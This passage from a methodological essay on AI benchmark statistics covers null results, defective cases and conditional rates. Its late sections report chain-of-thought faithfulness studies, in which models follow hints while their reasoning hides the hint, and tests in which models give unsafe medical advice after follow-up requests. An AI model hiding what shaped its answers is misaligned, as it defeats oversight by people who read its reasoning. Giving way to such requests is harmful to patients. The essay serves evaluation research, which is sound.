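Dropping invalid answers moves Qwen from third to first and GLM from second to third. Of the 306 invalid answers from all six models, 258 were on questions that ask for an interpretation of a particular person's chart (counts calculated from the published percentages). Every model scored lower on these than on questions about rules, so a model that left many of them unanswered was scored on an easier test. Li and Huang say that the scores without invalid answers should not replace the original scores, because they count only the questions a model answered.

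Under these bounds, GLM could have had at most 1,877 correct answers, fewer than the 1,883 Kimi already has, so Kimi is ahead of GLM on this list however the invalid answers would have turned out. Qwen could have had anywhere from 1,865 to 2,014, so its position relative to the other two is unknown. Kimi's lead over GLM applies only to this list. Li and Huang compared all 15 pairs of models on the original 3,000 questions using McNemar's test, corrected for multiple comparisons, and found significant differences in 11 pairs but none among the top three.

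Larson and Leach ran a similar check on 12 comparisons between prompts on the same model, rather than between models, and none changed sign. They first counted unparseable replies as errors, then kept only the documents for which all three prompts had produced a readable reply. For Mistral 7B, the second step removed 2,771 of 38,377 documents and raised accuracy by a similar amount on every prompt, roughly three points, so the prompts' order stayed the same. The largest shift in the table was in one of Mistral's comparisons, where the difference grew from 0.51 to 1.20 points.

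The two results are consistent. A ranking is most at risk when the models differ more in their share of null results than in their scores. Qwen's invalid share was 5.7 points higher than GLM's, while their scores were only 0.24 points apart.

### Which cases to compare on

When some results are null, a tester can compare models on the full list, on each model's own scored cases, or on the *common-case subset*, which contains only the cases with a verdict for every model. Suppose that models A and B both have null results on the same 20 cases, A alone has null results on another 10, and B alone has null results on another 60. That leaves 310 cases that both models completed. Suppose also that A failed 15 of the 60 cases missing only for B, and B failed 2 of the 10 missing only for A.

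| Cases compared | Model A | Model B | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list, null results as passes | 37/400 = 9.25% | 28/400 = 7.0% | Favours the model with more null results |
| Full list, null results as failures | 67/400 = 16.75% | 108/400 = 27.0% | Penalises the model with more null results |
| Each model's own scored cases | 37/370 = 10.0% | 28/320 = 8.75% | Favours the model that is missing harder cases |
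| Common-case subset | 22/310 = 7.1% | 26/310 = 8.4% | Leaves out cases that may be harder than average |

B has a lower failure rate than A when each is measured on its own scored cases, but a higher one on the cases that both completed. B looked better because it was missing results for 60 cases on which A failed 25% of the time.

The common-case subset allows pairing and removes differences caused by the models answering different cases. But its rates do not estimate failure rates on the full list, and both models' rates are probably too low here. Using the subset also cannot correct for null results that depend on what a model wrote. If a filter blocks most of B's harmful responses, the remaining cases are disproportionately those on which B behaved well, so B still looks safer relative to A than it is.

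The shared subset also shrinks as testers add models. If each of 12 models is missing a random 5% of the cases, about 54% of the list remains (0.95^12). Adding a thirteenth model would change the scores of the other twelve without anyone rerunning them. In HarnessSafe, one harness could not attempt 70 of the 328 cases, so a subset common to all seven harnesses could have at most 258.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a capability benchmark of 500 programming problems, often cover different subsets of the problems. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research organisation Epoch AI runs the test, GPT-5's score used 477 problems and Claude Sonnet 3.7's used 489. Later Anthropic releases used all 500. Epoch AI uses 484 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its equipment. For example, some need network access and others specify incompatible software versions.

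These are sound reasons to think that the missing results reflect the equipment rather than the model, but the scores still have different denominators. A model that solved 358 of 477 problems would score 75.1%. Over all 500, its score would be between 71.6% (if it failed the other 23) and 76.2% (if it solved them all). That 4.6-point range is large for this benchmark, since OpenAI reported that the best score had risen by only six points in six months. The lists of 477 and 489 problems share at least 466, so a paired comparison would be possible if both companies published their results for each problem.

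### Correcting defective cases

A fixed denominator also keeps defective cases in the score. If a defective case makes every model fail, it raises all the failure rates equally and doesn't change the differences between them. A defect that counts good behaviour as a failure is worse, because it can make the safer model look more dangerous.

Suppose a reviewer finds that 20 of the 400 cases given to X and Y are defective because their scoring rule treats a safe response as a failure. X failed 12 of these 20 cases. Y failed two, both of which X also failed.

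| Version | Model X | Model Y | Only X fails | Only Y fails | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (400 cases) | 40/400 = 10.0% | 28/400 = 7.0% | 15 | 3 | 0.008 |
| 2 (380 cases) | 28/380 = 7.4% | 26/380 = 6.8% | 5 | 3 | 0.73 |

Most of the evidence against X came from the defective cases. The tester should give the corrected list a new version number, rescore every model on it, and keep the version 1 results visible. If the tester published only the new results, readers could not tell whether X had improved or the list had changed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* announced this kind of replacement for the SWE-bench test set. Human reviewers had chosen its 500 problems from the original set, and OpenAI released their annotations for all the original problems. OpenAI later audited the replacement and found defects in it too.

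Some corrections need only the stored responses, while others require new runs. AusClinBench, the accuracy benchmark on Australian clinical rules, needed both because one question about rheumatic fever relied on a superseded clause. Epstein could rescore the answers that models had given without seeing the rule. But when the prompt included the outdated clause, the models had answered the wrong question, so none of the 28 models has a result for that version.

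In AusClinBench, a correction reached only some of the models. Epstein first labelled one immunisation question as having no settled answer, which kept it out of the score, and later relabelled it as settled. The scoring program uses the label stored with each run, so nine models tested in July have a denominator of 136, while most of the others have 137. One question can change a score by at most about 0.7 points, but that could decide the order of two models with close scores.

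Testers should also choose which cases to remove without looking at which models fail them. Xun and colleagues' 93 exclusions meet this standard because they depend only on the ministry's official answers. Li and Huang, however, used the models' results when they cut their 3,000 questions to 2,492. They removed only four of the 508 questions for being conflicting or near-duplicates. Most of the others were questions that all six models had answered correctly, which they removed to make the test harder. Every model's score fell by 3.9 to 5.9 points, but the ranking stayed the same.

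Removing cases on which all the models agree also makes the gaps between them look larger. Removing 100 of the cases that both X and Y pass would raise their failure rates to 13.3% and 9.3%. The gap would be 4 points instead of 3, though the models would still disagree on the same 18 cases. On the Bazi questions, the gap between the first- and last-ranked models grew from 10.4 to 12.4 points. Li and Huang treat the scores on the shorter list as descriptions of a selected set, and they publish the original scores and a list of the deleted questions beside them.

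### What the same denominator does not fix

When models are compared over the same cases, the same rule for null results, including retries, should apply to all of them. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), an accuracy benchmark for medical physics, the testers retried an item only if no response had come back. They did so for 32 items with Mistral Large 3 and 397 with Gemma 3 27B, one of whose runs had stopped partway through. They scored blocked, truncated and unparseable responses as they stood. They also reran Claude Fable 5.1 on the items where it had been blocked, but reported that run separately and left it out of the score. Including it would have given that model a second chance that the others did not get.

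Counting invalid answers as wrong can affect models unequally, even when the rule applies to all of them. In the Bazi tests, the two DeepSeek models ran through DeepSeek's own service and gave no invalid answers. The other four ran through a mixture of services, and each gave some invalid answers. Some of their penalty may be due to the services rather than the models.

Nor does a common denominator make two attack success rates comparable if one attack had 392 attempts per case and the other had one.

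Finally, two rates can be comparable and still not measure what matters. A language model produced the answer key for the Bazi questions, and Li and Huang say that the scores measure agreement with that key, not the ability to predict events. In MedSafe-Dx, a program derived the labels from existing data about each case. Cortico reports that 76 of the 156 patients labeled as needing escalation were labeled that way only because a second or third possible diagnosis was severe. A doctor might disagree with some of those labels, but every model is scored against them. A model could also avoid missed escalations by escalating every patient. GPT-5.2 had a low rate of missed escalations, but it escalated 67 of the 94 patients who did not need it.

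### What NIST's draft asks evaluators to report

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for running automated benchmarks on language models, and invited comments until the end of March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes three groups of practices, for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

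Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft's reporting practices. Under these practices, evaluators should quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft identifies two sources of uncertainty, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items, and warns that a statistical analysis may leave out others, such as prompt format. It describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

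A paired comparison requires each model's result on every case. If the testers of X and Y published only the totals, 40 and 28 failures in 400 cases, readers could not tell how many cases both models failed. If X had failed every case that Y failed, the models would disagree on only 12 cases and the p-value would be 0.0005. If they had no failures in common, they would disagree on 68 cases and the p-value would be about 0.18.

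The Princeton researchers want the final version to go further. They ran each task five times in a study of 14 models and recommend that evaluators report how much each task's result varies between runs. For X and Y, this would show how many of the 18 disagreements were stable differences between the models and how many might disappear in a second run.

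## Rates calculated only among failures

X and Y had the same 400 cases in their denominators. A conditional rate, such as "40% of the failures were severe", usually has a different denominator for each model, because two models tested on the same cases will usually fail different ones.

The matching *joint rate* is the share of all cases in which both things happen, in this example a failure that is also severe. An identity links the two rates:

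severe failures / all cases = (failures / all cases) × (severe failures / failures).

The severe-failure rate equals the failure rate times the share of failures that are severe. Someone who knows only that share can't work out how often severe failures happen.

### A higher severe share with fewer severe failures

Suppose a developer tests an old and a new version of a model on the same 400 cases.

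| Rate | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among all cases | 100/400 = 25.0% | 30/400 = 7.5% |
| Severe failures among failures | 20/100 = 20% | 12/30 = 40% |
| Severe failures among all cases | 20/400 = 5.0% | 12/400 = 3.0% |

The new version has fewer severe failures and fewer mild ones, but a critic could still truthfully write that its failures are twice as likely to be severe. Mild failures fell by 78%, from 80 to 18, while severe failures fell by only 40%. The severe share rises whenever severe failures fall by a smaller proportion than failures as a whole.

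A model's severe share can also fall because it has more mild failures. If the old version had failed another 100 cases mildly, its severe share would have been 20/200 = 10%, with the same number of severe failures.

### Why the denominator causes trouble

The new version's 30 failures are probably not typical of the old version's 100. If the update fixed the easier cases, the remaining 30 are the hardest, and the 20% and 40% rates are calculated on different sets of cases.

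A similar problem affects public data on self-driving cars. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that cars that drive more miles have more opportunities to crash, so a count of crashes does not measure risk. Dividing by miles helps, but companies choose their own routes and test conditions, so a low rate may partly reflect easy roads. Similarly, the model's own behaviour determines which cases are counted in a conditional safety rate.

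The denominator is also small. If 12 out of 30 failures are severe, the severe share is 40%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 24.6% to 57.7%. If 20 out of 100 are severe, the share is 20%, with an interval of 13.3% to 28.9%. If the two groups of failures were independent samples, the 20-point rise would have a margin of about 19 points, so the doubling is barely distinguishable from no change. Safer models produce fewer failures, which makes the estimate less certain. Two severe failures out of five is also 40%, but the interval is 11.8% to 76.9%, and the severe share is undefined for a model with no failures. *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, which measures how successful jailbreaks unfold, had only three successes to analyse in two of its 12 combinations of model and attack.

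The fall in severe failures from 20 to 12 is also uncertain, but for this comparison the developer can match results case by case. If all 12 of the new version's severe failures are among the old version's 20, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.008. If the two sets don't overlap, the p-value is about 0.2.

A judge's mistakes about mild failures affect the severe share too. Suppose 10 of the new version's 18 mild failures were false alarms. The severe share would then be 12/20 = 60%, while the severe-failure rate would still be 3.0%.

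### Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly

One widely quoted conditional rate comes from a knowledge benchmark rather than a safety benchmark. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 factual questions run by the company Artificial Analysis. The prompt tells each model to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades every answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The *hallucination rate* is

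incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted).

The hallucination rate's denominator excludes correct answers, so a rate of 81% does not mean that 81% of the model's answers were wrong. The share of all questions that the model got wrong is the hallucination rate multiplied by 1 minus the accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
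| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

These three models rank in the same order in both of the last two columns, but Gemini 3 Pro's position relative to GPT-5 changes between them. The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, higher than GPT-5's. However, Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on only about 40% of all questions (0.46 × 88%), compared with 49% for GPT-5.

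Learning new facts can raise a model's hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines the other 30, for a hallucination rate of 30/60 = 50%. After an update, it correctly answers 20 of the questions it used to decline. It still gets the same 30 wrong, but its hallucination rate is now 30/40 = 75%.

A similar effect may explain the scores of some recent models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, which describes the current version of the test, gives Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is still the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, Fable was wrong on about 22% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of about 69%. Claude 4.5 Haiku was also wrong on 22% of the questions in the original version, but its hallucination rate was only 26%. The two results are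 not strictly comparable, because the new version omits questions that had become too easy. But both rates are calculated only among the questions a model did not answer correctly, and Fable's is higher because it had fewer of those questions.

The hallucination rate is a sensible measure of how often a model that doesn't know an answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting it. The Decoder therefore treats a high rate as a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance. But a model that declined every question would have a perfect hallucination rate of 0%, so readers also need to see the model's accuracy. Jackson and colleagues publish both figures and rank models by the net score, whose denominator includes all the questions.

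### Unsafe replies after a safe start

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) uses a conditional rate to test whether a model that first withholds risky medical advice keeps withholding it. In each of its 500 fixed conversations, a user describes a serious illness, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, and plans to treat it without a doctor. Two follow-up messages ask for the same help in other ways, such as by asking what other patients would receive. A judge, GPT-4o, labels each reply safe, unsafe or "leaky", meaning it reveals relevant information about medicines but doesn't give usable advice. The *collapse rate* is the share of conversations with a safe first reply that later include an unsafe one.

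Two more invented models, H and J, show how this rate can mislead. Each has 100 conversations.

| Outcome | Model H | Model J |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe first reply | 10/100 = 10% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Collapse after a safe first reply | 27/90 = 30% | 4/40 = 10% |
| Unsafe at some point | 37/100 = 37% | 64/100 = 64% |

J's collapse rate is a third of H's, yet J gives unsafe advice in far more conversations. H might even be better at withstanding follow-up questions. This would be the case if J's 40 safe starts were in the easiest conversations, where H also started safely and collapsed only twice. H's other 25 collapses would then be in 50 harder conversations, where J gave unsafe advice straight away. In the 40 conversations that both models started safely, H's collapse rate would be 5% and J's would be 10%.

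Jamil and Schmitt publish the counts for all eight models they tested, so readers can compare the rates.

| Model | Unsafe first reply | Collapse after a safe first reply | Unsafe at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 102/418 = 24.4% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 162/417 = 38.8% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 193/398 = 48.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 267/396 = 67.4% | 74.2% |
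| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 232/327 = 70.9% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 304/371 = 81.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 174/219 = 79.5% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 355/369 = 96.2% | 97.2% |

Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek v4 Pro show the same reversal as J and H, but a much smaller one. Llama has the lower collapse rate but is unsafe at some point in more conversations, because more than half of its first replies are already unsafe. The evidence for this reversal is weak, since the 95% intervals for the two collapse rates largely overlap (74.1% to 84.7% for Llama and 78.0% to 85.7% for DeepSeek). The other six models have the same rank in both columns, so ranking the models on this benchmark by collapse rate would at most swap Llama and DeepSeek.

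Dividing the collapses by all 500 conversations would not have prevented that mistake. Llama's rate would be 174/500 = 34.8%, well below GPT-5.4's 53.4%, mainly because 275 of Llama's conversations were already unsafe at the first reply and so could not collapse later. The share of conversations that are unsafe at some point covers every route to harm, including those this joint rate leaves out. For Llama, that share is 453 of 500, made up of 275 unsafe first replies, 174 collapses and four conversations that began with a leaky reply.

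The judge affects both the numerator and the denominator of the collapse rate, since its verdict on the first reply determines whether a conversation is included in the denominator. On a random sample of 400 conversations, the judge's labels gave a collapse rate of 54.7%, while the labels two physicians agreed on gave 60.1%.

### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Safety researchers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading it, but this works only if the reasoning includes what influenced the answer. One common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question and checks whether the model follows the hint without mentioning it. Among the answers that the hint influenced, the *faithfulness rate* is the share whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

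*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts a 2025 Anthropic study that reported faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These percentages don't show how often hidden influence occurred. For Claude, it would have occurred in 7.5% of all hinted questions if the hints had changed 10% of its answers, and in 37.5% if they had changed half.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and published enough counts to calculate both kinds of rate. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. An answer counted as influenced if the model switched to the option the hint suggested. Young excluded one hint, which only reordered the options, from the main faithfulness analysis. The other five influenced 10,276 of 29,880 answers, or 34.4%. The judge found an acknowledgement in 7,161 of those, a faithfulness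 rate of 69.7%. The remaining 3,115 are 30.3% of the influenced answers and 10.4% of all 29,880.

The rates for individual hints show a clearer reversal than TAF-MED does. Each hint has 5,976 runs. The last column is calculated from Young's counts and percentages.

| What the hint claims | Influenced answers | Acknowledged among influenced | Influenced without acknowledgement, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
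| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 15.7% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 7.7% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 10.6% |
| Someone took this answer from a restricted database | 3,232 | 79.4% | 11.1% |

The hint about an earlier answer has by far the lowest faithfulness rate, but it also has the lowest rate of hidden influence, because models seldom followed it. The restricted-database hint has the highest faithfulness rate and more hidden influence than three of the other four. (Young's text ranks the expert hint above the grading hint for influence, whereas the counts put them the other way round. This doesn't affect the comparison between the first and last rows.)

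Model rankings can change in the same way. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest faithfulness rate, 39.7%, compared with 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B, but hints influenced Qwen's answers about twice as often (44.6% versus 22.4%). Multiplying each model's influence rate by the share of influenced answers in which it didn't acknowledge the hint gives hidden influence in about 14% of runs for both. These products are approximate because the influence rates seem to include the sixth hint.

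The measured faithfulness rate also depends on the wording of the hints and on the judge. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the Anthropic study, and that the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. More explicit hints can also change which answers enter the denominator. A different classifier raised the overall faithfulness rate on the same 10,276 answers from 69.7% to 82.6%.

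In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) instead divides by all hinted trials. Under ordinary instructions, 11 models mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials, or 20.7%. This is much lower than Young's 69.7%, but Mehta's denominator includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so there was no influence to disclose. The different denominators may explain only part of the gap, because the two studies also used different models, hints and detection methods.

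Mehta sorts the trials into six categories, three of which cover trials where the model chose the hinted answer. The joint rate would be the number of silent trials in these three categories divided by the number of all trials, and the conditional rate would be the same number divided by the total in the three categories. Both would be slightly rough, because a model may choose the hinted answer through its own mistake rather than because of the hint. Young removes many such cases by comparing the model's answer with the one it gives without a hint.

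### Questions that need a conditional rate

Conditional rates remain useful. A safety team that reads a model's reasoning wants to know how likely it is to notice when something has improperly influenced an answer. That probability is conditional on the influence, like a judge's sensitivity. The joint rate is less useful here because it depends on how often hints appear and how often they work. Young put a hint in every hinted prompt, but misleading hints may be much rarer in real use. The conditional rate might still carry over, provided the influenced answers resemble those in the test.

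The severe share can help a company plan for the failures that remain. If its reviewers examine every failure that users report, a severe share of 40% means they should expect two in five reports to be urgent, so they may need a different procedure even though the total has fallen. The share can also indicate that an update fixed mostly mild problems and that the next one should focus on severe ones.

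The collapse rate can reveal a weakness that first replies don't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% compared with 33.8%), but when its first reply was safe, it collapsed within two follow-up questions 96.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. To fix this, a developer would need to train the model to remember the user's stated plan, since improving only its first replies would leave the problem in place.

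*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026; a different team from the one behind HarnessSafe) uses both kinds of rate. It tested 30 models on 941 tasks from the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. The tasks cover six phases of care, from the first examinations to follow-up after treatment, and a judge checks each response against criteria written for that patient.

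Their safety violation rate is the share of all eligible tasks in which the response breaks at least one safety criterion. For the median model, it was 22.1% in diagnosis, 37.6% in treatment and 87.7% in staging, where the model has to determine how far the cancer has spread. A high average score can hide such violations because a single broken criterion barely lowers the average. In treatment tasks, one Qwen model had an average safety score of 95.1 out of 100 but a violation rate of 26.6%.

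Other results in the evaluation separate *omissions*, where the response leaves out something necessary, from *errors*, where it gets something wrong. In the first examinations, models omitted 33.4% of the required decisions and made errors in 0.3%. In staging, they omitted 3.1% and made errors in 48.2%. Dividing by the failures in each phase gives an error share of about 1% in the first examinations and 94% in staging. These shares suggest different remedies. A checklist might help with forgotten blood tests, while in staging, models need to apply the rules for classifying tumours better. The full rates show how much each phase could improve.

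Zhang and colleagues also compared a standard prompt with a detailed checklist prompt on the same tasks. The checklist improved the quality of decisions in 50.06% of treatment tasks. They calculated how often the safety score fell only among these improved responses, and the rate was 23.31%. Multiplying the two rates shows that better decisions came with lower safety in about 12% of all treatment tasks. This product is approximate because both figures are averages across models and some responses had no applicable safety criteria. The 12% is closer to the overall frequency of the trade-off, but the 23% is the relevant risk for anyone who would accept a response because its decisions had improved.

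### When conditional rates compare fairly

Two models' conditional rates are easiest to compare when the models' results do not affect which cases are in the denominator. TAF-MED includes 100 scenarios that its designers classified as life-threatening before any model ran, so a failure rate among those scenarios has the same denominator for every model. A tester could also have experts decide in advance in which cases a failure would cause severe harm.

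When an outcome determines the denominator, the tester can sometimes make that outcome the same for every model. Jamil and Schmitt suggest starting every model from the same safe first reply. All 500 conversations would then enter every model's denominator, and differences in collapse would reflect only the later replies. A model might behave differently after a reply it had not written, so the test would measure resistance to follow-up questions rather than the complete behaviour of the deployed system.

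Another option is to compare the models on a common-case subset, as with H and J, using only the conversations that both models started safely. Llama started safely in 219 of the 500 conversations and DeepSeek in 371, so the subset would contain between 90 and 219 conversations. The result would not apply to conversations in which either model failed immediately.

If neither option is available, similar denominators make the comparison somewhat more trustworthy. Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 started safely in 418 and 417 conversations, and a few different cases could not explain the gap between their collapse rates of 24.4% and 38.8%. The comparison would be much weaker if one model had started safely in 418 conversations and the other in 40.

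For any comparison, readers need the conditional rate's numerator and denominator, its interval, the share of the full list included in the denominator, and the rate of the harm in question across the full list. For the new version in the first example, a complete entry would read: "12 of 30 failures were severe (40%, 95% interval 25% to 58%); 30 of 400 cases failed (7.5%); severe failures occurred in 12 of 400 cases (3.0%)." If some cases had null results, the entry should also include their number.
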